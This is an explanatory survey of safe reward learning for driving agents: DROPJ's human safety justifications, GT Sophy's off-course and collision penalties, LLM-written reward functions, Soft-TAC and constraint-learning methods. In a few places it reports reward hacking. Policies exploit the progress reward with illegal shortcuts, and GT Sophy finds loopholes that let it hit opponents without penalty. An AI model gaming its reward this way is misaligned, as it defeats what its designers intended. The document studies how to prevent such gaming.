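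*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the work by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, shows one planning round in which the totals range from −1.55 for a continuous right turn to 0.80 for one step to the right followed by 14 steps straight ahead.

DROPJ combines the safety answers and the speed answers into one reward, so it penalizes leaving the road but sets no limit on it. A later section covers methods with a separate cost model.

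### Speed and grass, with and without reasons

To find out which ingredient mattered, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with ReQueST and with three intermediate versions, all using answers from a real person:

| Method | Source of the clips | Feedback | Answers for the best model | Feedback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Optimisation | Good, unsafe or neutral | 3,675 | 102 min |
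| DROS | Person driving | Good, unsafe or neutral | 2,205 | 61 min |
| DROP | Person driving | Preference, no ties | 500 | 59 min |
| DROPe | Person driving | Preference, ties allowed | 500 | 62 min |
| DROPJ | Person driving | Safety questions, then preference | 500 | 66 min |

The safety questions added only about half a second per answer compared with DROPe. The method starts from 600 existing recorded drives, and the 66 minutes don't include the time spent recording them. If each drive took 30 seconds, like those inside the world model, someone without recordings would need about five more hours at the keyboard.

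Each trained model then drove ten random tracks. The conference version gives averages for two weight settings that isolate the effect of the safety reasons. With the safety reasons, the car earned 2,097 points and spent 0.0% of its steps on the grass. With both weights at 1, which is equivalent to DROPe, it earned 2,423 points and spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues observed that the DROPJ car slowed down for bends, while cars trained without safety reasons often did not and briefly ran onto the grass or spun.

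The score understates the loss of progress because it already includes the deductions for grass. Adding back the 63 points gives about 249 new patches per drive without safety reasons and 210 with them, a drop of about 16%. The faster car earns 389 more points for track covered but spends 63 steps on the grass, so the two cars would tie if the game deducted about 6.2 points per step on grass instead of 1.

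Statistical tests support the trade-off. DROPe and DROPJ differed significantly in both return (p = 0.0058) and grass rate (p = 0.0215), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models drove alike. DROPJ also had a significantly lower grass rate than DROP, the version without ties (p = 0.0036), but its lower return could be chance (p = 0.16). The gain in return from letting a person drive inside the world model (DROS compared with ReQueST) narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.06).

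These tests compare the best model from each method over ten drives. They account for chance differences between tracks, but not for how the results might change if a different person gave the answers or the models were trained again. Ten drives are also too few to rule out that a model occasionally drives onto the grass.

For comparison, DrQ-v2, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, was trained directly in the game with the game's score as its reward. It reached about 2,800 points, the highest return, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training, the equivalent of 50 complete drives. Even after training it didn't avoid the grass entirely, which is to be expected when driving on grass lowers the score so little. Kazantzidis and colleagues count zero unsafe training steps for DROPJ, because its policy isn't trained in the real game. That count excludes the deliberate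 errors in the recorded drives. With a physical car, someone would have to make those errors or already have recordings of them.

### What the weights and the theorem show

Kazantzidis and colleagues back their results with a theorem that reward models learned with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. The proof assumes that the safety weight is larger than the default weight and that both are above 0.5, so safety labels lie further from 0.5 than speed labels. How strongly a pair pushes the reward model equals the distance between the pair's label and the predicted probability. When the model predicts 0.5, a safety pair pushes with a strength of 0.5 and a speed pair with a strength of 0.25.

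This argument applies to an undecided model but not to a trained one. Once the scores favour the better clip by 3, the predicted probability is 0.95. A safety pair then pushes the gap wider with a strength of only 0.05, while a speed pair pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.20, because its label of 0.75 corresponds to a smaller gap. More importantly, the proof doesn't bound how often the car leaves the road. It also doesn't cover errors in the world model, or moments when all 15 candidate sequences lead onto the grass.

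The weight experiments in the conference version by Kazantzidis and colleagues show that the theorem's condition isn't enough in practice. The team tried four values for each weight. The results for the two highest safety weights were:

| Default weight | Return, safety weight 0.9 | Steps on grass | Return, safety weight 1 | Steps on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,272 | 13.1% | 1,986 | 0.2% |
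| 0.75 | 1,332 | 11.7% | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 1,095 | 21.7% | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 547 | 19.2% | 2,423 | 6.3% |

A default weight of 0.6 with a safety weight of 0.9 meets the condition, yet the car spent twice as much time on the grass as it did with both weights at 1. The safest settings all combine a safety weight of exactly 1 with a lower default weight. A likely reason is that a safety weight of 0.9 gives even the safety pairs a finite target gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. That is only twice the gap of 1.1 that a default weight of 0.75 sets between two safe clips, so a few good stretches of road could outweigh an excursion onto the grass.

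### Potholes and other cars

In the second version of the game, Obstacle Car Racing, the track also has potholes and slow-moving cars. A pothole abruptly slows the car when a wheel touches it. A script steers the other cars along the road. The team measures safety by the share of steps spent on the grass and the shares of potholes and cars hit among those passed.

Each hazard has its own weight. The person names the most serious reason for the choice, for example a collision rather than a touch of grass, and only the weight of that reason determines the label. More answers were needed as the game got harder, from 1,000 with potholes to 1,500 with potholes and cars. At the measured 9.07 seconds per answer, 1,500 answers take nearly four hours.

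With potholes only, the car drove on grass less, hit fewer potholes and earned a higher return with a default weight of 0.75 and safety weights of 1 than with every weight set to 1. The return rose because hitting potholes loses time. Small changes to the safety weights shifted the balance between the two hazards. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the pothole weight to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When they lowered the grass weight to 0.95 instead, the car steered well clear of potholes, even if that meant driving onto the grass.

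Once other cars were added, setting every weight to 1 worked about as well as lowering the default weight to 0.75. Both versions scored slightly under 2,000 points, and the lower default weight reduced collisions but increased contact with grass and potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that the ordinary preferences now included safety information, because the annotator disliked clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it hadn't reached it by the end of the clip. Giving those preferences less weight also reduced the effect of that safety information. In the simple game, discounting the speed answers had kept the car off the grass, but this result didn't fully carry over to a game with three hazards.

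Compared with setting every weight to 1, lowering individual safety weights had these effects:

| Weight lowered to 0.98 | Grass | Potholes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | More | Very few hit | None hit |
| Potholes and cars | Almost none | More hit | More hit |
| Cars | Almost none | Slightly more hit | More hit |
| Potholes | Slightly less | More hit | Slightly more hit |

In the last two rows, one kind of accident leads to another. A collision often pushes the car into a nearby pothole, so a lower weight for cars also raises the number of potholes hit. A car slowed by a pothole is more likely to be hit by another car. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this the carry-over effect and advise setting the weights carefully where hazards interact. With a weight of 0.75 for cars, the collisions knocked the car off its route.

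A developer can't work out a violation rate from these weights. Even a small change, such as lowering one weight from 1 to 0.98, replaces an unlimited gap between scores with a target gap of ln 49, or about 3.9. The number of extra potholes the car hits as a result depends on the track, the traffic and the other weights, and the developer can find it only by letting the car drive.

### When people disagree or make mistakes

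A second annotator judged the same 600 pairs of clips from the original game. Both annotators skipped 172 of them, for example because the world model had produced a garbled picture or the case was ambiguous. Of the remaining pairs, 325 were critical, meaning that at least one clip was unsafe, and 103 showed two safe clips, so only about a quarter of the usable pairs gave direct information about speed.

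The two people disagreed on 6 of the 293 critical pairs that both answered (2%) and on 22 of 97 pairs of safe clips (23%). It is much easier to agree on whether a car is on the grass than on which of two bends it took better. The 2% leaves out 32 critical pairs that only one person was willing to judge. Counting these as failures to agree raises the figure to 38 of 325, or 12%. The doubtful cases near the edge of the road are the ones in which a safety margin is at stake.

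A DROPJ model trained on the second annotator's answers earned 2,086 points, close to the original model's score, and also stayed off the grass, but its car came near the edge slightly more often. Kazantzidis and colleagues think this is because the second annotator usually accepted borderline clips as safe, while the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them.

The team also introduced deliberate errors by changing the answers to 60% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. DROP and DROPe became much worse, whereas DROPJ lost some return but still stayed almost entirely off the grass. DROPJ held up better because a wrong answer about two safe clips can move its label only from 0.75 to 0.25, whereas in the other methods it moves the label from 1 to 0.

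Errors in critical pairs did far more damage. DROPJ's grass rate held up somewhat until 10% of those answers were wrong, but beyond 15% DROPJ and the other methods collapsed. Those error rates are well above the 2% disagreement between the two annotators, but both annotators understood the task well and could skip anything unclear. The errors in the test were also random. A person who consistently misjudges one situation, such as a car running wide out of a bend, could skew the reward model there with far fewer wrong answers.

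To guard against mistaken answers, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose training several reward models on answers known to be correct, then asking the person to recheck any new answer that clearly differs from the models' joint prediction. In a preliminary test on deliberately corrupted answers, this method caught obvious mistakes.

### Narrower roads and different colours

Kazantzidis and colleagues ran further tests in which they changed the game after training. The car could drive the track in the opposite direction, and a wider road made little difference. On a narrower road, DROPe's car couldn't stay on the track unless the team adjusted the planner. DROPJ's car generally stayed on the road even where it barely fitted. It also stayed on the road in most very sharp bends, sometimes by stopping. The team describes these tests in words and gives no violation rates, so the size of DROPJ's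 advantage is unknown.

Stopping counts as a success here because the safety measure covers only driving on the grass. The stopped car resembles the parked car in the reward audit by Knox and colleagues, which avoids every crash but never reaches its destination. On a road with other traffic, stopping in the middle of a bend can cause an accident.

The car still drove adequately when only the grass or only the road changed colour, but it drove much worse when both did. From the preferences, the reward model had probably learned to associate this game's grey with road and its green with danger, so it had neither cue once both colours were gone. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest varying colours, textures and lighting in the training data. Gymnasium already offers a version of the game that changes the track and background colours on every drive.

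The method is less sensitive to the amount of recorded driving. With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the world model could barely reproduce a bend, yet DROPJ's car lost little in return or safety, while DROPe's lost more. With 10 drives, planning failed for both. The version with obstacles generally needed more recordings. The code, recordings and trained models are public in ilkaza's *DROPJ* repository, so other teams can repeat these tests and measure the missing rates.

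Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that plain preferences may suit a real car race and that DROPJ would be better for safety-critical places such as city centres, but neither suggestion follows from their experiments. The car trained without safety reasons wins under a score that deducts 1 point for each step on the grass. Under Formula Student's rule, which voids a run if the car leaves the track completely, the slower DROPJ car could easily win. The game also lacks a city centre's pedestrians, traffic lights and drivers who react to one another. The team has not yet tried DROPJ on a physical vehicle, and suggests a laboratory robot as a natural next step.

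## Gran Turismo: penalties for leaving the track and learned driving styles

Gran Turismo is a PlayStation racing game with realistic car physics, and its best players compete for world titles. Sony AI, a research division of Sony, has used it since 2020 to train GT Sophy, a series of driving policies that lap faster than the best human players. Unlike Car Racing, the game has opponents who compete with the driver, and human judges called stewards penalise unsporting driving in its competitions.

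*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version. The policy sets the steering and throttle or brake ten times a second. It receives a map of the track for roughly the next six seconds of travel and the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Training started from scratch on 10 to 20 consoles, each running up to 20 cars. Within a day or two, the policy was faster than 95% of the players in a reference dataset. It then trained for at least nine more days, accumulating over 45,000 hours of driving, to gain the last few tenths of a second.

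### The reward function and the off-course penalty

The main reward is progress. If p(t) is the point on the centre line closest to the car at step t, measured as a distance along the track, then

progress = p(t) − p(t−1)

This reward has an obvious loophole. A car that drives straight across the inside of a bend gets credit for all the centre line it skipped. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, saw some policies gain an unfair advantage through such illegal shortcuts. The reward function therefore includes an off-course penalty, which Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, define as

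off-course penalty = −[s(t) − s(t−1)] · |v(t)|

Here s(t) is the total time the car has spent with at least three tyres outside the track limits, and |v(t)| is its speed. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the penalty measures how far the car drove off the course during the step. If it measured only time, a car could reduce its penalty for taking a shortcut by crossing the grass faster.

The penalty has a weight of 10 and progress a weight of 1. Assuming that the units are metres and metres per second, a car that cuts a chicane at 50 m/s and is off the course for 0.4 seconds covers 20 metres in that time and loses 200 points. The shortcut increases the total reward only if it gains more than 200 metres of progress. This is a penalty in the sense of the first section, with λ fixed at 10. It does not apply when only two tyres are over the line.

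Wurman and colleagues tested removing the off-course penalty on the Maggiore track. The share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%, and the average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. The penalty therefore did not slow the car on this track. Grass and gravel offer little grip, and the penalty also gives the policy feedback early in training about where to drive.

The complete reward function for races, from Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, has these terms:

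| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the centre line | 1 |
| Off course | −(added time off course) × speed | 10 |
| Barrier | −(added time touching a barrier) × speed | 20 |
| Collision, by speed | −(speed difference between the cars)² | 0.5 |
| Collision, fixed | Constant penalty for any contact | 6 |
| Overtaking | Distance gained on each nearby car | 3 |
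| Steering | Two penalties for abrupt or inconsistent steering | 0.5 and 5 |

The barrier penalty stops the policy from bouncing off walls to turn more quickly. Wurman and colleagues found that a policy trained on progress alone may follow a fast opponent rather than risk passing, so there is also an overtaking reward, which turns negative when an opponent gains ground.

The weights imply an exchange rate between passing and crashing, similar to the one the indifference test calculates for road driving. The overtaking reward counts opponents from 40 metres ahead to 20 metres behind, so a complete pass earns 60 × 3 = 180 points. If the fixed penalty is 1 before weighting, a brief contact at a speed difference of 5 m/s loses 0.5 × 25 + 6 = 18.5 points. One pass therefore offsets the penalties for more than nine such contacts, although each contact may also slow the car and reduce its progress.

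### What the stewards and test drivers contributed

Racing rules tolerate some accidental contact, and stewards judge fault from the context, but the game reports only that two cars touched. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team changed its collision penalty. The team first penalized every contact, whoever caused it, and the cars sometimes braked needlessly near opponents. With a very large penalty, a car pulled over, waited for the others to pass and then drove on alone.

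The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that its own car caused. It considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so it wrote rules by hand based on the available data and conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the policy hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before the first public event, the cars raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The cars pushed opponents out of the way and blocked aggressively, and the team was told that stewards would disqualify them.

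In the remaining week, the team combined three penalties:

- a small one for any contact, which closed the loopholes;
- one for hitting a car from behind, which grows with the square of the speed difference;
- one for contact that the policy had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight, used only on the Circuit de la Sarthe.

At the first event, on 2 July 2021, GT Sophy was faster than the human drivers in all three solo time trials, by between 0.2 and 1.8 seconds a lap. Its four cars lost the team competition to four top players. They received two collision infractions and a warning, while the humans received one infraction. After another round of changes, GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52.

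A policy's collision rate can depend on the opponents it trained against, even when the penalties in the reward function stay the same. In Sony AI's comparison, policies that had practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, because those drivers behave too much alike. Policies trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive.

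In this project, stewards and test drivers watched finished policies and said which were too aggressive, and engineers changed the reward formula in response. A retired competitive player also helped choose the racing situations for the policy to practise. The project never used people's judgements as labels for a reward model. Revising the formula this way is trial-and-error design, but of the kind that Knox and colleagues consider legitimate, because it corrected the designers' idea of fair racing.

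### Racing from camera images

GT Sophy uses a track map and exact opponent positions, which would be hard to obtain in a real car. Vasco and colleagues therefore trained a policy that takes as input only a 64 by 64 pixel image from the front of the car and measurements such as speed and acceleration. Only a second network, used during training to estimate future rewards, receives the track map.

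In time trials on three tracks, this policy beat the fastest lap by any of more than 130,000 human players. It did so on 94% of its laps at Monza and on nearly all laps at the other two tracks. It also drove closer to the track limits than the fastest human. In one chicane, it lost only 16.5% as much speed as that player and gained 0.24 seconds. This left little margin for error, and the policy also couldn't complete a lap when Vasco and colleagues changed the lighting by changing the time of day.

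Lee and colleagues extended the method to races against 19 built-in opponents, adding a memory so that the policy could track cars that had left its view. Starting last, the policy outperformed a former world champion on two tracks and beat most of the champion's results on the third, Sarthe. But at Sarthe it spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. GT Sophy, which receives the opponents' exact positions, had less contact there than the camera-based policy.

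For each trained policy, Lee and colleagues tested the version with the largest winning margin among those with less collision time than the champion's worst race. This rule limits collision time, whereas the reward function contains only penalties. The limit didn't hold perfectly, because the selected policy had more contact in the 500 test races than expected from the selection results.

### Reward functions written by a language model

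Ma and colleagues asked whether AI models could do most of the design work that had taken Sony's engineers years. Their system starts with one sentence: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". It then goes through four rounds of the same steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions as program code, including the weights.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with preferences collected in earlier rounds.
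3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares the policies in pairs. It receives video and driving data in 15-second clips and describes how the two cars drove. A language model reads the descriptions and picks the better car, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best policy and writes comments, which the language model uses to revise the reward function.

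Human feedback enters only in the last step, as text about one policy per round. Ten people familiar with the game judged some of the same pairs to check the automatic comparisons. The model agreed with them 74% of the time, and they agreed with one another 79% of the time. The model's agreement with them fell to 63% when it had only video and no driving data.

The final test was a four-lap race from last place against 19 built-in opponents. Ma and colleagues recorded how long each policy spent in contact with other cars and how long it spent off the course. They automatically gave last place to any policy that exceeded the limit on either, however fast it was. They set each limit at the highest value among five GT Sophy policies, so GT Sophy passed by definition. Meeting the limits shows that a policy drives as cleanly as GT Sophy, but not that stewards would accept its driving.

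They ran the full system and two simpler versions ten times each:

| Version | Within both limits | Better average place than GT Sophy | Best policy's distance to the first car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system, with a language model's comments instead | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

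On average, GT Sophy finished 318 metres from the first car, and an expert human player finished 549 metres from it. Human comments most clearly helped policies stay within the limits on contact and time off the course. Without the comments, the system could still produce a fast policy, but seven of its ten policies exceeded at least one of these limits. All the comments came from one member of the team, so another person's comments might have worked better or worse.

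The filter probably contributed little, because each round produced only ten preferences. Ma and colleagues found that it needs around 100 to predict reliably which reward function will give the better policy.

The language model had little trouble choosing the right terms for the reward function. All 200 reward functions that the team analysed included progress, collisions and track limits. Setting the weights was harder. When the team adjusted only the weights of a poor reward function to imitate the best one, the resulting policy improved in one case. In another, it finished in a higher position but collided more.

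### Measuring agreement and training on it

Muslimani and colleagues, also working with Sony AI, tried to learn such weights from preferences. Their starting point is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), the measure behind Ma and colleagues' filter. It compares a person's preferences with the order in which a reward function ranks the same pairs of trajectories:

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y)]

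P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function scores as equal, and Y is the number that only the person scores as equal. Without ties, the formula simplifies to (P − Q) / (P + Q). Agreement on 90 pairs out of 100 then gives 0.8, complete agreement gives 1, and complete disagreement gives −1.

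Designers can calculate the TAC without training a policy. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple landing game. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen TAC scores, compared with 20% when they hadn't. Without the scores, four of the five reward functions never produced a landing on the target, and the fifth almost always did. Even with the scores, practitioners needed 44 attempts on average, so the team wanted to learn the weights automatically.

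The TAC itself is unsuitable for gradient-based training because it changes only when a pair switches order. Soft-TAC replaces the abrupt switch with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC = average of y · tanh[α · (G₁ − G₂)]

Here G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets its steepness. Training minimises 1 − Soft-TAC. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches the TAC without ties.

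The important difference from the cross-entropy loss is how each treats a pair that the reward model gets badly wrong. The table shows how strongly a single pair pushes the two scores in the direction of the label, with α = 1:

| Preferred trajectory's score minus the other's | Push, cross-entropy | Push, Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
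| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

The worst errors have the most influence on training under cross-entropy and almost none under Soft-TAC. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that has a single weight w. Four correct comparisons each favour a larger w, with a score difference of w, and one wrong comparison favours a smaller w, with a difference of 2w. Under cross-entropy, w stops rising at about 0.53, where the upward push from the four correct comparisons, 1.5 in total, equals the downward push from the wrong one. Under Soft-TAC, the push from the wrong comparison fades faster than the others as w rises, and w had reached 2.3 when training ended.

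The team also proves that wrong labels don't change the best Soft-TAC reward if each label is more likely right than wrong. The proof assumes that α is infinitely large and that some available reward function fits all the correct labels. The experiments used α = 1, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. Because Soft-TAC is insensitive to large errors, it may discard a rare preference against a dangerous but fast manoeuvre as noise if that preference contradicts most of the data.

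### Fast driving

The first Gran Turismo test was to learn a reward for fast driving, and its labels didn't come from people. The game's built-in drivers completed 56 time trials in 19 different cars, and a program preferred whichever trajectory had the shorter lap time. This gave 1,429 comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues then learned only the weight on progress and left every other weight fixed. They trained new policies on the Circuit de la Sarthe and tested them in all 552 of the game's cars:

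| Reward | Progress weight | Lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Default, set by hand | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |

The figures are averages over six training runs, and a lap counts as incomplete after 1,800 seconds. As in the small example, cross-entropy stalled at 0.5 because a few comparisons that the reward model got wrong cancelled out the many it got right. The model made these errors because a reward with one adjustable weight couldn't reproduce every ranking. Careless judgements can't be the cause, since a program compared the lap times.

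The two learned rewards agree with the lap times almost equally well. Their TAC is 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy, a difference of about four comparisons out of 1,429. But the resulting policies differ by seven seconds a lap, so a high TAC on recorded laps doesn't guarantee a fast policy. Soft-TAC's weights ranged from 3.9 to 8.2 across the six runs and probably depend partly on when training stopped, so the value of 7.0 isn't a precise estimate of anyone's preference.

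Raising the progress weight while keeping the penalties fixed makes every penalty smaller relative to the reward for progress. If the off-course penalty had its usual weight of 10, one metre off the course would cancel the reward for 20 metres of progress under the cross-entropy reward, 10 under the default and 1.4 under the Soft-TAC reward. Muslimani and colleagues measured lap times and incomplete laps in this test, but not time off the course, so some of the 5.3 seconds gained over the default may have come from driving more beyond the track limits.

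The gain was smaller on a second track, Maggiore, where policies trained with the reward learned from Sarthe averaged 135.9 seconds a lap, compared with 137.4 for cross-entropy and 136.3 for the default.

### Aggressive and timid driving

For the other two styles, the labels reflected behaviour in races. Muslimani and colleagues recorded 79 races and derived 118 preferences from them, ordered from aggressive to timid. In the main text, they attribute the order to behavioural indicators, such as collisions and leaving the track, but in the appendix they describe experts who ranked videos without seeing any statistics. These accounts are compatible if the experts looked for those signs in the videos. This time the team learned only two weights, for overtaking and for the speed-based collision penalty, so any change in off-track driving is a side effect.

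Each test was a three-lap race against 19 built-in opponents, starting from last place. An off-track instance is any moment when at least one tyre leaves the track, which is stricter than the three-tyre rule that Vasco and colleagues use in training. Final places run from 0 (first) to 19 (last).

| Style and reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Collisions | Off-track instances | Final place |
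|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | about 0 | 24.05 | 7.90 | 16.63 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 0 | 18.98 | 3.94 | 16.62 |
| Aggressive, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.28 | 3.65 | 16.01 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 18.19 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 | 2.47 | 2.75 | 17.47 |
| Timid, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.40 | 2.48 | 16.98 |

The default appears twice because the team saved many versions of each policy during training and picked those that best showed the intended style. With identical reward weights, the choice of version alone changed the number of collisions from 4.40 to 9.28. A developer can therefore make a policy noticeably more or less aggressive without changing the reward function.

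The timid reward models fit their own labels badly. Their TAC is between −0.32 and −0.24, which means they rank most pairs in the wrong order. One likely reason is that the method didn't allow negative weights, so the models could stop rewarding overtaking but couldn't penalise it. The policies still drove timidly, as one would expect with a larger collision penalty and no reward for passing. Their caution is therefore weak evidence that the models learned what the experts meant by timid. The aggressive Soft-TAC rewards fit much better, with a TAC of 0.77.

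The timid Soft-TAC policy had fewer collisions and left the track less often than the default, but it finished about 1.2 places lower. All three differences were statistically significant.

Aggressive driving brought no such trade-off. The aggressive Soft-TAC policy had 2.6 times as many collisions as the default and left the track more than twice as often, yet it attempted no more passes (4.03 against 4.02 per race) and finished slightly lower, though the difference in place was not significant. Muslimani and colleagues explain that contact can spin a car around and running onto slippery ground slows it down, which cancels out what it gains by crowding opponents. Removing the off-course penalty from GT Sophy similarly led to more violations and slower laps.

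The test can't rule out a small benefit from aggression. Given the variation between training runs, the true effect could range from a gain of nearly one place to a loss of about two. All the policies also finished near the back of the field, so the result may not hold for a policy as strong as GT Sophy, which has more chances to turn a risky pass into a better position.

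## Safety limits learned from separate human labels

DROPJ collects people's safety judgments separately but merges all their answers into a single reward. Other methods keep judgments of safety and progress apart. People say which clip shows better progress and, separately, whether each clip is safe. Training then maximises progress under a safety constraint, so extra speed cannot make up for unsafe driving.

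### Fitting a cost model to safety labels

A cost model predicts a cost for each moment of driving and learns these costs from safety labels. Let Ĉ be the sum of the predicted costs in a clip and b a cut-off. A common link between the sum and the label is

P(a person calls the clip unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − Ĉ))

Suppose b is 1 and a clip has predicted costs of 0.2, 2.5 and 0.3 at three moments. The costs sum to 3, and the predicted probability that the person calls the clip unsafe is 0.88. If the person calls it unsafe, the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13 and training barely changes the model. If the person calls it safe, the loss is 2.13 and training lowers the predicted costs. Unlike comparisons, these labels establish an absolute level of safety.

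A label covers a whole clip, so the model has to infer which moment was unsafe. *Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives every moment the label of its clip and trains a classifier on the moments. Many of these labels are wrong, but the classifier can still learn which moments are unsafe if there are enough clips. For example, ordinary cruising might appear in 60 safe clips and 20 unsafe ones, and tailgating in 2 safe clips and 18 unsafe ones. The classifier then puts the probability of danger at 25% for cruising and 90% for tailgating, and a cut-off of 50% penalises only tailgating. However, hard braking just before a collision also appears mostly in unsafe clips, so the model may learn to penalise the braking even though it didn't cause the danger.

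The method collects new labels only when the policy drives in ways unlike those already labelled. On robot benchmarks and in simulated driving, the resulting policies came close to policies trained with the true cost function.

### Raising the multiplier while cost exceeds the limit

Training can now use the learned cost in the constrained problem. The self-adjusting weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is updated by the same rule as before, but using the policy's average predicted cost instead of its true cost.

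Suppose a car drives at 30 km/h plus 10x km/h. Its reward is 2x, and the cost model predicts x² unsafe moments per trip. The best policy for a given λ maximises 2x − λx², which gives x = 1/λ. With a limit of 0.25 unsafe moments per trip, a step size of 1 and λ starting at 1, the first three updates are:

| Update | λ | Speed | Predicted cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 40.0 km/h | 1.00 | +0.75 | 1.75 |
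| 2 | 1.75 | 35.7 km/h | 0.33 | +0.08 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 35.5 km/h | 0.30 | +0.05 | 1.88 |

Further updates bring λ to 2, the speed to 35 km/h and the cost to the limit. The multiplier doesn't swing back and forth as it did in the corner-cutting example, because here a small rise in λ slows the car only slightly. But the cost stays above the limit until λ reaches 2, so a developer who stops training early gets a car that is a little too fast.

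The limit also applies only to the unsafe moments that the model predicts. If the model misses half of all unsafe moments, the car in this example will settle at a speed at which more than 0.25 actually occur per trip.

### Constraints and penalties when the task changes

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) tests whether driving rules carry over to new situations better as a constraint or as a penalty. The simulator has a three-lane road, and each drive lasts 20 steps. The constraint limits a weighted sum of six faults to at most 1. The weights are 0.8 for getting too close to another car, 0.5 for driving backwards, 0.3 each for speeding and leaving the street, 0.05 for leaving the lane and 0.02 for driving at an angle to the road.

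The team used the same rules in three scenarios. In the first, the car should keep a target speed. In the second, it should pull over to the right. In the third, it should again keep a target speed, but three vehicles block the road.

A penalty weight that suited the first scenario failed in the other two. It was so strong in the second that the car didn't pull over, and so weak in the third that the car tried to squeeze between the vehicles. With the constraint unchanged, the car pulled over in the second scenario and stopped before the roadblock in the third. Even when the team retuned the penalty for each scenario, the smallest weight that met the limit earned less reward than the constraint did.

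This comparison gave both versions the true rules, so it shows the advantage of a constraint that is already correct. The limit also applies to a single sum, so a car can offset some speeding by keeping a greater distance from others.

In a separate experiment, the algorithm had to learn the rules from computer-generated yes-or-no answers about whether a driving program was acceptable. The team's method, Adaptive Constraint Learning, requests answers only about programs that could still be the best choice. It stops requesting them for a program once the answers show that the program is clearly acceptable or unacceptable, or once a better one has proved acceptable.

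The method needed about 100,000 answers to give a statistical guarantee of finding the best acceptable program. With narrower, hand-tuned error margins, it lost that guarantee but needed only about 1,000 answers and still found the right program in every test. DROPJ's annotator needed nine seconds per answer. At that rate, 1,000 answers take two and a half hours and 100,000 take more than ten days of non-stop work. In the worst case, halving the distance between the limit and the program closest to it quadruples the number of answers needed.

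### Limits inferred from safe drives

People can also show what is safe by driving. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that infers limits from drivers who all drive safely but have different, unknown goals. Engineers choose which events to count, and CoCoRL records how often each driver causes them.

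Suppose one safe driver speeds in 10% of steps and follows too closely in 4%, while another speeds in 2% and follows too closely in 16%. A policy that drives like each of them half the time would speed in 6% of steps and follow too closely in 10%. The limits are unknown, but both drivers respect them, so this policy must too. CoCoRL treats every such mixture of the demonstrations as safe and everything else as forbidden, then looks for the policy with the highest reward inside the safe region.

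The test took place at a four-way intersection in highway-env, a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. The true limits, hidden from the algorithm, were:

| Event | Maximum share of steps |
|---|---|
| Speeding | 20% |
| Too close to another car | 20% |
| Off the road | 10% |
| Collision | 5% |

A program produced the demonstrations. In one test, they contained only left and right turns, and the new car had to go straight. In another, the surrounding drivers were cautious in the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards.

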